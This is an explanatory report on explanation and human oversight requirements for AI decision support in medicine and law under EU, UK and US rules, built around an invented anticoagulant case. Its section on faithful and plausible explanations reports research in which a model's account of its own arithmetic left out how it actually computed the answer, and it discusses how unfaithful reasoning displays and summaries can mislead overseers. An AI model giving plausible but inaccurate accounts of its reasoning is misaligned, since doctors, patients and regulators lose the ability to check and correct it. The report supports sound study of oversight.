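# Explainability and human oversight requirements for AI decision support in medicine, law and other safety-critical professions

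## What do explanation, oversight and control mean for an AI tool that advises a professional?

Decision support is software that gives a recommendation, a ranking or a risk estimate to a trained person, who then makes the decision. Doctors use it to choose drugs and read scans, lawyers use it to find precedents, and judges use it to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Older tools apply fixed rules or statistical formulas. Many newer ones run on large language models, programs that generate text, and can give written reasons with their advice. Lawmakers and professional bodies generally expect the professional to understand the advice and remain in charge. The meaning of that expectation depends on how "explanation", "oversight" and "control" are defined, and people use all three words loosely.

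In an invented case, a doctor sees an outpatient with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke. An AI tool reads the patient's record and recommends a new anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less readily. Beside the recommendation, the screen shows some reasoning: the kidneys clear part of this drug, and the patient's latest blood test shows normal kidney function, so the standard dose is suitable. All of this is correct, but the doctor has known the patient for years and knows that the patient often skips tablets, which the record does not mention. The new drug in this case wears off quickly, so a missed tablet matters. The recommendation may therefore be wrong for this patient, even if it is right for most patients with the same record.

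### Four things that people call an explanation

If the doctor asks why the tool recommends this drug, a developer could offer any of four answers.

One source of information about an AI tool is its development and test record, which covers what data went into the system, which patients took part in the testing, how often the recommendations were wrong and for whom. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a position paper on AI in medicine, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) regard this record as the proper basis for trust. They borrow a comparison with drugs from the ethicist Alex John London. Doctors often prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, because good clinical studies show that it helps certain patients in certain circumstances, and the use of an AI tool could be justified in the same way. This is a strong argument about whether a clinic should adopt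 a tool, but it helps less with an individual patient, who may be an exception to a good average result. Lack and colleagues would probably not dispute this, since they hold that medical judgement draws on information from every available source and that an AI output cannot be its sole basis.

Input attribution is narrower, identifying only which parts of the input mattered for a particular output, often as a heat map over a text or image. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat a heat map as a set of claims that researchers can test. They erase the parts that the map marks as most relevant and see whether the output changes, then erase the least relevant parts and see whether it stays the same. For the anticoagulant, that would mean deleting the kidney result and running the tool again. If it recommended the same drug and dose, kidney function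 probably did not drive the original recommendation. This conclusion is only probable because the test assumes that each input contributes independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg report without endorsing. Age and kidney function overlap, so a model that used both might give the same answer without one of them. For this doctor, a plain list of everything the tool had read might be more useful than any heat map, because the doctor would easily notice that the tablets were missing from it.

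A developer could instead point to supporting evidence, meaning the trials, guidelines and dosing rules that justify the recommendation. The doctor can look these up and use them to judge whether the advice is good. Their validity does not depend on how the software reached its output, and they do not show why it gave that advice.

The last kind of explanation is the model's chain of thought, the text it generates before its answer. The kidney passage on the doctor's screen comes from this text. It is easy to mistake for the other kinds of explanation because it mentions a laboratory value, which looks like input attribution, and a dosing principle, which looks like supporting evidence.

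Researchers make the same mistake. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In 217 of them, the central claims depended on the chain of thought accurately describing the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, but that sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

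### Where the displayed reasoning comes from

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is the text the model produces this way before its final answer. According to Barez and colleagues, a user can get one by asking the model to think step by step, or developers can use examples and rewards to train the model to produce one.

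The intermediate text often improves the answer. Lack and colleagues describe its practical purpose as extra space for computation. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle whose two shorter sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. It first works out and writes down that the third side is 13. That number is now part of the text from which the model computes everything later, so it only has to add 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 centimetres.

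The written steps can influence the answer, but they may not mention everything else that influenced it, because each token also depends on many numerical operations that never appear as words. On hard problems, the model may be unable to reach the answer without the written steps, and some researchers argue that the text then comes much closer to showing how the model actually reached the answer. Experiments have to determine how often this happens.

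The doctor may not be looking at that text anyway. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its models may generate anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning for one problem. The company doesn't show the raw text but provides a summary on request. Google's *Gemini thinking*, a guide to the Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, likewise offers "thought summaries". Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of documentation for the Claude models, states most explicitly that no setting returns the raw chain of thought and that a separate model writes the summary. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 return even the summary only if the tool's developer requests it. The Chinese company DeepSeek's models, by contrast, return the chain of thought itself alongside the answer, according to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

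Companies withhold the raw reasoning for several reasons. Anthropic says it does so to prevent misuse, and adds that leaving out the summary lets the answer start sooner. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, written for people who run the company's freely downloadable models, warns that raw reasoning may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions to the model. The firm that builds the clinical tool can then show users even less. Lack and colleagues note that users sometimes see only status labels such as "planning" or "analysing".

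"Reasoning display" here means whatever reaches the user after all this. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, and perhaps they usually do. Still, a doctor who finds nothing about missed tablets in the display cannot tell whether the model never considered them or the summary left them out. Google's guide nonetheless recommends summaries to developers as a way to see how the model "arrived at its conclusion".

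### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether a display deserves that description depends on its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer was correct.

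A bedside calculator that adds one point for each risk factor and prints the points gives a faithful explanation, because the printed sum is the calculation. Barez and colleagues cite an example of a plausible explanation that is not faithful, from work on an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers traced the model's internal activity as it added 36 and 59, and found ordinary addition features working together with something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described the school method of adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. The description was clear and arithmetically correct, but it left out the lookup table.

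Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. It need not record every internal operation. They split the idea into four conditions, which the anticoagulant case can illustrate:

- Causal relevance: each stated step makes a difference. If "kidney function is normal" could become "kidney function is poor" without any change in the recommendation, the step was idle.
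- Causal dependence: the recommendation really comes from the stated reasoning, and not from, say, a drug name that someone had already typed into the request.
- Completeness: no critical factor is missing from the account.
- Soundness: the steps meet the relevant standards of correct reasoning, logical or legal.

The paper says that soundness is not strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly and report its reasoning accurately, but then describes all four conditions, including soundness, as jointly necessary. The first position is better, because a faithful report of bad reasoning would expose the mistakes a professional is checking for.

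An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. Barez and colleagues consider a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. Some researchers argue that the textbook account still helps the doctor verify the diagnosis, but Barez and colleagues answer that it may also encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. Both points seem right, and they concern different kinds of explanation. The textbook account can be good supporting evidence for the diagnosis even though it misreports how the model reached it. Similarly, the kidney passage might help the doctor check the dose even if kidney function played no part in the model's choice of drug.

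Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot establish an explanation's faithfulness by reading it and finding it sensible. Anyone who could judge it that way would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that better user performance with explanations does not establish faithfulness. Their counterexample is a hypothetical tool that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the tool had relied on.

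They also expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies, and they prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. Six years later, there is no agreed way to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that uses their definition, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because researchers rely on indirect tests whose results vary across tasks and models.

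### Who needs the explanation

How faithfully an explanation must reflect the model's reasoning depends on the reader. A doctor with a few minutes to make one decision needs information that would reveal whether a dosing recommendation is wrong for the patient. A list of the inputs and a reference to the dosing rule may make an error easier to spot than a long account of the model's reasoning would.

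The affected person, here the patient, needs grounds to object. A patient told that the recommendation assumes a tablet every day might well admit to missing some. It matters a great deal to the affected person that the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. If the display lists previous convictions but the defendant's postcode drove the score, defence counsel will spend the hearing contesting the relevance of the convictions instead of the use of the postcode.

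A regulator or auditor looks at the tool across thousands of decisions. For that review, the records of how the tool was developed and tested matter most, along with logs of what it recommended and what people then did. The tool's chain of thought about a single patient adds little, even if it reads well.

### Oversight, automation bias and control

Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and stepping in to prevent or correct harm. Under the European Union's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page), oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Among other things, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard, override or reverse it. An override is a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, as when the doctor remembers that the patient skipped tablets and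 prescribes something else.

The same article requires that these people be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestions without adequate checking or to miss what it does not flag. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. Automation bias is much older than language models, and researchers have documented it in aviation and medicine.

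Psychologists distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. A person commits an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation, as when the doctor reads the tidy passage about kidneys and signs the prescription without stopping to think about the missed tablets. An error of omission is a failure to act because the machine gave no prompt. Suppose the tool also warns of dangerous drug combinations. No warning appears, so the doctor does not ask about painkillers from the pharmacy, and the patient is taking one that raises the risk of bleeding. The Act's definition refers to relying on "the output", which fits commission better than omission because the absence of a warning is not clearly an output. Laux and Ruschemeier call the definition scientifically simplified, though not for this reason.

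A doctor's agreement with the tool does not prove bias, because the doctor may have weighed the recommendation carefully. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, bias is hard to prove when nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. Control is also hard to observe from outside, because real and apparent control look the same when the tool is right. A doctor with real control can detect wrong recommendations and change the outcome, and does so more often than would happen by chance. A doctor with only apparent control formally approves each prescription but lacks the knowledge, time, authority or willingness to change one for good reason.

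The anticoagulant case therefore raises two questions that must be answered separately. The first is whether the passage about kidney function gives the doctor, the patient and the regulator the explanation that the rules require. The second is whether the doctor will notice when the recommendation is wrong, as it is for this patient, and prescribe something else.

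## What do European Union and UK rules require?

The two relevant EU laws are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The AI Act is a product-safety law whose strictest duties fall on organisations that build or use tools it classes as "high-risk". The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, protects people whose personal data an organisation processes, whether or not the software is high-risk. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU and rewrote the part about automated decisions in 2025.

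### How a tool becomes high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes by which an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The first applies when the AI is a product, or a safety component of a product, that must be assessed by an outside body under certain EU product laws. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, which include some uses in courts, policing, public services and recruitment.

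Medical software usually falls under the product route. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. Rule 11 puts software that informs diagnostic or treatment decisions in at least class IIa, and in class III if a bad decision could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any device in class IIa or above before it goes on sale, and that requirement makes the AI high-risk. The anticoagulant tool would easily qualify as high-risk, since the wrong drug could lead to a stroke or a fatal bleed. Software that only books the clinic's appointments would not qualify, because it has no medical purpose.

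*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency. The change has little effect on the anticoagulant tool, because the software is itself the device.

Annex III of the EU AI Act classifies tools for courts as high-risk. Point 8(a) covers systems intended to help a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Recital 61 justifies the classification on the grounds that bias, errors and opacity in these systems could harm the right to a fair trial.

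The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page on the Commission's help site, lists as high-risk a system that drafts judgments and one that reads the facts of a case, picks out precedents and suggests how they apply. A search engine that finds cases by keyword or area of law is not high-risk. Neither is software that transcribes hearings, though this could change if it also selected the key arguments for the judge.

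Article 6(3) exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they only perform narrow procedural tasks, do preparatory work or improve work that a person has already finished. Proofreading a judge's draft is exempt. So is comparing a finished draft with the case file and pointing out facts the draft seems to have missed, provided the software does not suggest how to resolve them. The order of work therefore matters legally, because a model that proposes findings before the judge writes anything is high-risk, while one that checks for gaps afterwards may not be. Systems that profile people cannot be exempt, so a tool that scores a defendant's likelihood of reoffending would not qualify.

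Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a tool can be high-risk even if it only gives advice and a professional makes the decision. Classification depends only on the system's intended purpose, so a provider cannot take a system off the high-risk list simply by adding a human reviewer. The reviewer's role is relevant only as evidence that the system's task is narrow or preparatory.

A law firm's own research tool usually falls outside point 8(a), even if it does exactly what a judge's tool does, because the firm works for its client and not for the court. According to the same guidelines, "on behalf of" is meant to cover private bodies to which a public authority has outsourced its work. There are two likely exceptions. A lawyer who sits as an arbitrator may be using the tool in dispute resolution. A provider may also market one product to both courts and firms. The product's intended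 purpose then includes a listed use, and a firm that buys it is arguably using a high-risk system. The guidelines are still a draft and do not bind the courts, so this boundary is not settled.

### What the provider must build and disclose

Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it under its own authority. For the anticoagulant tool, the software company would be the provider and the hospital would be the deployer.

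Article 13 sets out what the provider owes the deployer. Under the amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. It must also come with clear instructions for use, which include:

- the intended purpose, the tested level of accuracy and anything foreseeable that could reduce that accuracy;
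- known or foreseeable circumstances in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people, and what input data it needs;
- the human oversight measures, including any technical aids to interpretation.

Good instructions for the anticoagulant tool would warn that the recommendation assumes the patient takes the tablets, and that the record may not show whether they do.

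The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 therefore does not require every high-risk tool to give reasons for each recommendation. The provider must enable the deployer to interpret and use the output, but can choose how to do so. Displaying the system's reasoning may or may not achieve this.

Article 14 also begins with design. The provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can do this through features of the software, through measures that it specifies for the deployer to carry out, or both. Article 14(4) then lists five abilities that the people in charge of oversight must have, "as appropriate and proportionate":

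- **Understanding and monitoring.** They can understand what the system does well and badly, and can watch for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour. A doctor would know that the tool reads only the record, and somebody at the hospital would notice if it began to recommend the new drug to almost everyone.
- **Awareness of automation bias.** They can stay aware of this bias, which the Act stresses for systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, as decision support does.
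- **Interpretation.** They can interpret the output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available. If the screen shows "80%", the doctor should know whether this is the patient's chance of benefit or the software's confidence in its advice.
- **Refusal and override.** They can decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or can override its output.
- **Intervention.** They can interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and it comes to a halt in a safe state. This fits a machine better than an adviser. For the anticoagulant tool it might mean that the hospital can switch the recommendations off without losing access to patients' records.

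Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make it possible for a doctor to understand an AI tool's limits and to override its recommendations. A doctor who remembers that a patient missed some tablets needs the first ability to see that the tool cannot know this, and the second to prescribe something else. Article 14 does not require the doctor to use either ability, and it sets no minimum share of wrong recommendations that overseers must catch.

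The AI Act's rule on automation bias places the duty mainly on providers, who can supply a warning and a training video but do not control the workload or the length of appointments at a hospital. Laux and Ruschemeier criticise this division of responsibility as uneven because some causes of the bias lie in the workplace. They also question whether the Act should require only awareness, since a person can know about a bias and still have it. They propose that technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI and hold both providers and deployers to account.

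A provider that follows a harmonised standard, an official technical specification published under EU law, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. According to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Europe's standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for these standards. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. No harmonised standard yet explains what "effectively" means in Article 14.

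The Act goes beyond making oversight possible in one area, remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The rule does not cover medicine or the courts, where having a second person check every recommendation would take a lot of staff time.

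### What the hospital or court must do

Article 26 contains most of the deployer's duties. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. They must follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. They must also ensure that any input data they control is relevant and sufficiently representative. If they have reason to think normal use creates a serious risk, they must suspend use of the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

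Competence and training concern the individual, while authority and support depend on the employer. A junior doctor who fully understands the tool may still lack authority if a department head questions every override. Support would naturally include time to check a recommendation, but Article 26 does not mention time, and it expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. It also does not require the overseer to be the professional who uses the tool, so a hospital could put a safety team in charge of monitoring and leave individual overrides to its doctors. That may be sensible, as long as each group knows its job.

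Article 26 is stricter than Article 4, the Act's general rule on staff knowledge. Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of AI systems of any risk class, including a law firm whose research tool is not high-risk. The European Union weakened it in 2026, and organisations must now take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy" but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The amendment did not change Article 26, so an overseer of a high-risk system must still have the necessary competence.

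Deployers must also tell people if a system on the Annex III list makes or assists decisions about them. A litigant would therefore learn that a judge had used a high-risk research tool. For criminal cases, Article 26 refers to the separate EU directive on police and criminal justice data. Article 26 does not give patients this right when a tool is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

### Can a patient or litigant demand an explanation?

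Article 86 of the AI Act gives affected persons a right to an explanation from the deployer when the deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

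The required explanation is of a decision that somebody took with the help of AI, not necessarily of the model. A deployer could probably comply by stating what the system recommended, how much weight the decision-maker gave to it and what other factors counted. Such an account is quite useful to the affected person, and most professionals could write it without technical knowledge. The consumer organisation BEUC expects more. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the information must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. That could be hard if the account stops at the system's output.

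The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, excluding those for critical infrastructure. Most medical software is high-risk through device law and is not on the list. As the article is worded, the patient in the anticoagulant case therefore has no right to an explanation, however serious the consequences of the recommendation.

Some health tools are covered because Annex III lists their use. These include systems that triage emergency patients, systems that price health insurance and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential services. The AI Act Service Desk gives the example of software that evaluates whether a person is eligible for preventive screening, such as a mammogram. The 2026 amendments expressly recognise that a tool can be a medical device and also have a listed use. An emergency triage tool might be both,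 in which case its patients could rely on Article 86 to demand an explanation for their place in the queue but, oddly, not for the drug they are then given.

Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. A commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. The GDPR may limit Article 86 less in decision support, because the GDPR's right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement.

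### When the duties begin

Articles 13, 14 and 26 were due to apply in August 2026. The European Union postponed them because the standards and the national authorities were not ready, and it set different dates for the two ways a system can be classified as high-risk.

| AI Act rule | Who owes it | To whom | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13: interpretable output and instructions | Provider | Deployer | 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
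| Article 14: a system that people can oversee | Provider | Deployer and its overseers | Same dates |
| Article 26: competent overseers, monitoring and logs | Deployer | Overseers, provider and authorities; affected persons for Annex III systems | Same dates |
| Article 86: explanation of a decision | Deployer | Affected person, for most Annex III systems | 2 August 2026, but with little effect before December 2027 |

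Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the postponement is limited to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

The transitional rule in Article 111(2) supports the same conclusion. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its provider and deployer only if the system's design changes significantly afterwards. This rule covers every Annex III system now in use. Article 86 is probably best read as being in force but having almost nothing yet to apply to, though a court could decide otherwise.

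The transitional rule depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market, so a company could sell an unchanged model to new hospitals for years after August 2028 without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities, which should include tools for courts, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Providers of tools based on language models may benefit less from the exemption because they often replace the underlying model, which could count as a "significant change" in design.

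Medical software could also end up with lighter duties. A new Article 2(13) requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it can limit certain AI Act requirements because product law already gives equal or better protection. The requirements it may limit include Articles 13 and 14 but not Article 26. Device law has long required instructions for use, which overlaps with Article 13, but an equivalent of Article 14's list of abilities would be harder to find.

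A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices to Section B of Annex I, where almost none of the AI Act applies directly. Legislators moved machinery there in July 2026, but not medical devices. Unless Parliament and the Council adopt the device proposal, Articles 13, 14 and 26 are still due to apply to high-risk medical software in August 2028.

### The GDPR and decisions without a human

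The GDPR already protects patients and customers. Its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. For decision support, this is usually the hospital or firm that uses the tool. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent, with tighter conditions for health data. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

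In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it less certain that having a professional decide keeps decision support outside Article 22. The case, SCHUFA (C-634/21), concerned a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how the company had calculated her score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

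The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led lenders to refuse almost every application for a consumer loan. The judges also worried that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the lender would have to explain a score it didn't have the information to explain, while the company that understood the score would owe no explanation.

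It is unclear how far the Court's ruling applies to medicine and law. A lender who receives little more than a number differs from a doctor who examines the patient or a judge who hears both sides. But a clinic whose doctors accept every recommendation within seconds looks more like the lender. The Court did not say how strongly a person must draw on an output before human involvement stops counting. A high rate of agreement with the system does not show on its own that this point has been reached, just as it does not show automation bias on its own.

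If a decision counts as automated, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the Court explained this phrase in Dun and Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit check found that she was not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how the company behind the check had assessed her.

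The Court ruled that the controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, easy to access and intelligible. Providing an algorithm, a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. The controller might instead tell the person how much the outcome would have changed if their personal data had been different. If the controller claims that a trade secret is at stake, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides what the person may see.

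The word "actually" in that ruling means that a plausible explanation is not enough if it describes principles the software never applied.

The patient in the anticoagulant case still gains little from this. If the doctor really made the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and Article 15(1)(h) gives the patient no clear right to information about the tool's logic. Article 86 of the AI Act does not help either, because the tool is a medical device. The patient can ask for a copy of their personal data, which should include any stored recommendation about them. National law on informed consent may also require the doctor to discuss the reasons for the treatment, but neither of these gives the patient a right to know how the software reached its advice.

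In November 2025, the Commission proposed turning the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also specify that a controller may rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. It is separate from the AI Act amendments, which expressly leave the GDPR unaffected. Article 22, as the Court interprets it, remains the law unless Parliament and the Council adopt the change.

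### Human involvement and effective oversight

The GDPR focuses on whether a human had a real part in a particular decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act focuses on whether the system's design enables humans to oversee it effectively. A hospital that meets one of these requirements may therefore still fail the other.

Suppose the anticoagulant tool has every feature that Article 14 of the AI Act requires, but the clinic allows thirty seconds per prescription and doctors sign whatever appears. The provider may have met its obligations, but the clinic has probably failed to give its overseers enough support under Article 26, and a court might well treat the prescriptions as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Now suppose that a careful doctor talks to the patient, thinks the case through and makes the decision, but the software does not show which data it used or where it tends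 to fail. Article 22 is satisfied because a human made the decision. The provider has still breached Article 14, because the doctor cannot properly interpret the output or recognise when it is wrong.

A trained doctor with enough time and a well-designed tool could still consider its recommendation for a few minutes, forget about the missed tablets and sign. The patient would then get the wrong drug, even though everyone may have complied with both laws.

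### The UK test of meaningful human involvement

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful", but Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations about which cases do or don't meet the standard.

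The new articles generally make it easier to automate decisions. Organisations can take significant decisions without human involvement on most of the usual legal grounds, provided they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22B still tightly restricts decisions that rely on health data or other sensitive information. A British hospital therefore has nearly as much reason as before to make sure its doctors are really involved, while a lender has rather less.

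The UK data protection regulator's *Guidance on AI and data protection* describes what counts as real involvement. Reviewers must actively check the recommendation and must not apply it routinely. They need the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh and interpret it, and consider all the available input data and other relevant factors. The regulator placed this guidance under review after the 2025 Act became law, so the details may change. UK courts may also take account of the SCHUFA ruling, but it does not bind them because it came after the UK left the EU.

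Under that guidance, a doctor who compares the recommendation with what the patient has said about missed tablets is clearly involved in a meaningful way. A doctor who reads only the passage about kidney function and then signs is much harder to classify. That doctor has the authority and competence to refuse the recommendation and has read the reasons on the screen, but has considered only information the tool had already used.

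## What do United States rules require of AI tools used by clinicians?

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's AI Act. Clinical AI tools come under separate bodies of law on medical devices, health records software, discrimination, insurance and malpractice. Device law comes first because it determines whether a federal agency examines a tool before doctors use it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software that helps to diagnose or treat disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's guidance document *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, sets out the agency's current interpretation of that exemption.

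### The four criteria

Software escapes regulation as a device only if its intended use meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
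3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Criteria 1 and 2 sort software by the data it uses. A single blood glucose result is medical information, but the readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. The FDA counts even five consecutive heartbeat intervals from a monitor as a pattern. Software that analyses patterns or scans is a device however good its explanations are. The anticoagulant tool would probably meet both criteria, because it uses a diagnosis, a kidney test result and other ordinary entries in the patient's record.

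Under Criterion 3, the software may inform a professional's judgement but must not replace or direct it. Software that advises patients directly does not meet this criterion. The software may give a professional a ranked list of options, and one of the FDA's examples is a list of treatments for atrial fibrillation, but it may not instruct them to use a specific treatment.

The FDA has softened its position on software that offers only one recommendation. Its 2022 guidance treated a single specific output, including a risk score for a particular disease, as failing Criterion 3. The agency still reads the criterion this way, but now says it does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other criterion. Under this approach, called enforcement discretion, the software legally remains a device, and the FDA could reverse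 this policy.

The anticoagulant tool recommends one drug, although doctors can usually choose among several for atrial fibrillation, so on a strict reading the new policy does not cover it. But the FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic, even though several antibiotics are often suitable. The developer could avoid the doubt by listing several drugs in order of preference. That might settle the legal question but make little difference in practice, because a busy doctor may just choose the first drug on the list.

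### What independent review requires

Criterion 4 is the part of US device law that comes closest to a requirement for explanation. To meet it, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling give the professional:

- the intended use, including the intended users and patients;
- the inputs the software needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be;
- a plain-language summary of the method, such as an expert panel, statistical modelling or machine learning;
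- a description of the development data, so that professionals can judge whether it represents their own patients;
- the results of validation studies, including any groups of patients for whom performance is untested or highly variable;
- relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted data.

The FDA expects developers to provide adequate background information even if the software is complex or proprietary. It also warns against information overload and advises developers to start with the details that matter most to the decision. Some developers may need to test their design with users.

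Most of the list covers how the tool was developed and what evidence supports it. Only the last item concerns the individual patient, although the FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to that patient. Displaying the tool's reasoning could therefore provide only part of the information the agency recommends.

In one example, the FDA concludes that software suggesting follow-up options after a mammogram is a device, even though its developer discloses a lot about it. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, and the labelling describes its purpose, users, patients and outputs. The decision is not urgent. But the professional cannot tell what the software takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the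 recommendations.

In another example, a tool that ranks depression treatments by analysing a database of clinical studies also fails. It identifies the patient information it uses, but it doesn't provide the full study reports or show which studies best match the patient. A tool for end-stage kidney disease passes because it names the guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's information matches their criteria and indicates when an expected input is missing.

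These recommendations would help the doctor in the anticoagulant case, though perhaps not enough. The software should flag a missing kidney result. But if the developer never included missed tablets among the inputs, the software has no empty field to flag, and the doctor could discover the omission only from the list of inputs. The FDA also says that the software's recommendations should rest on inputs that do not omit material information. Arguably, a tool for choosing a short-acting anticoagulant fails this test if it ignores whether the patient takes tablets reliably, but the guidance does not settle how much information a developer must include.

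### Why urgent decisions fail

In the FDA's view, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet Criterion 4, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that analyses a patient's record and sounds an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is therefore a device. So is software that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a patient with a suspected stroke should go to a major stroke centre.

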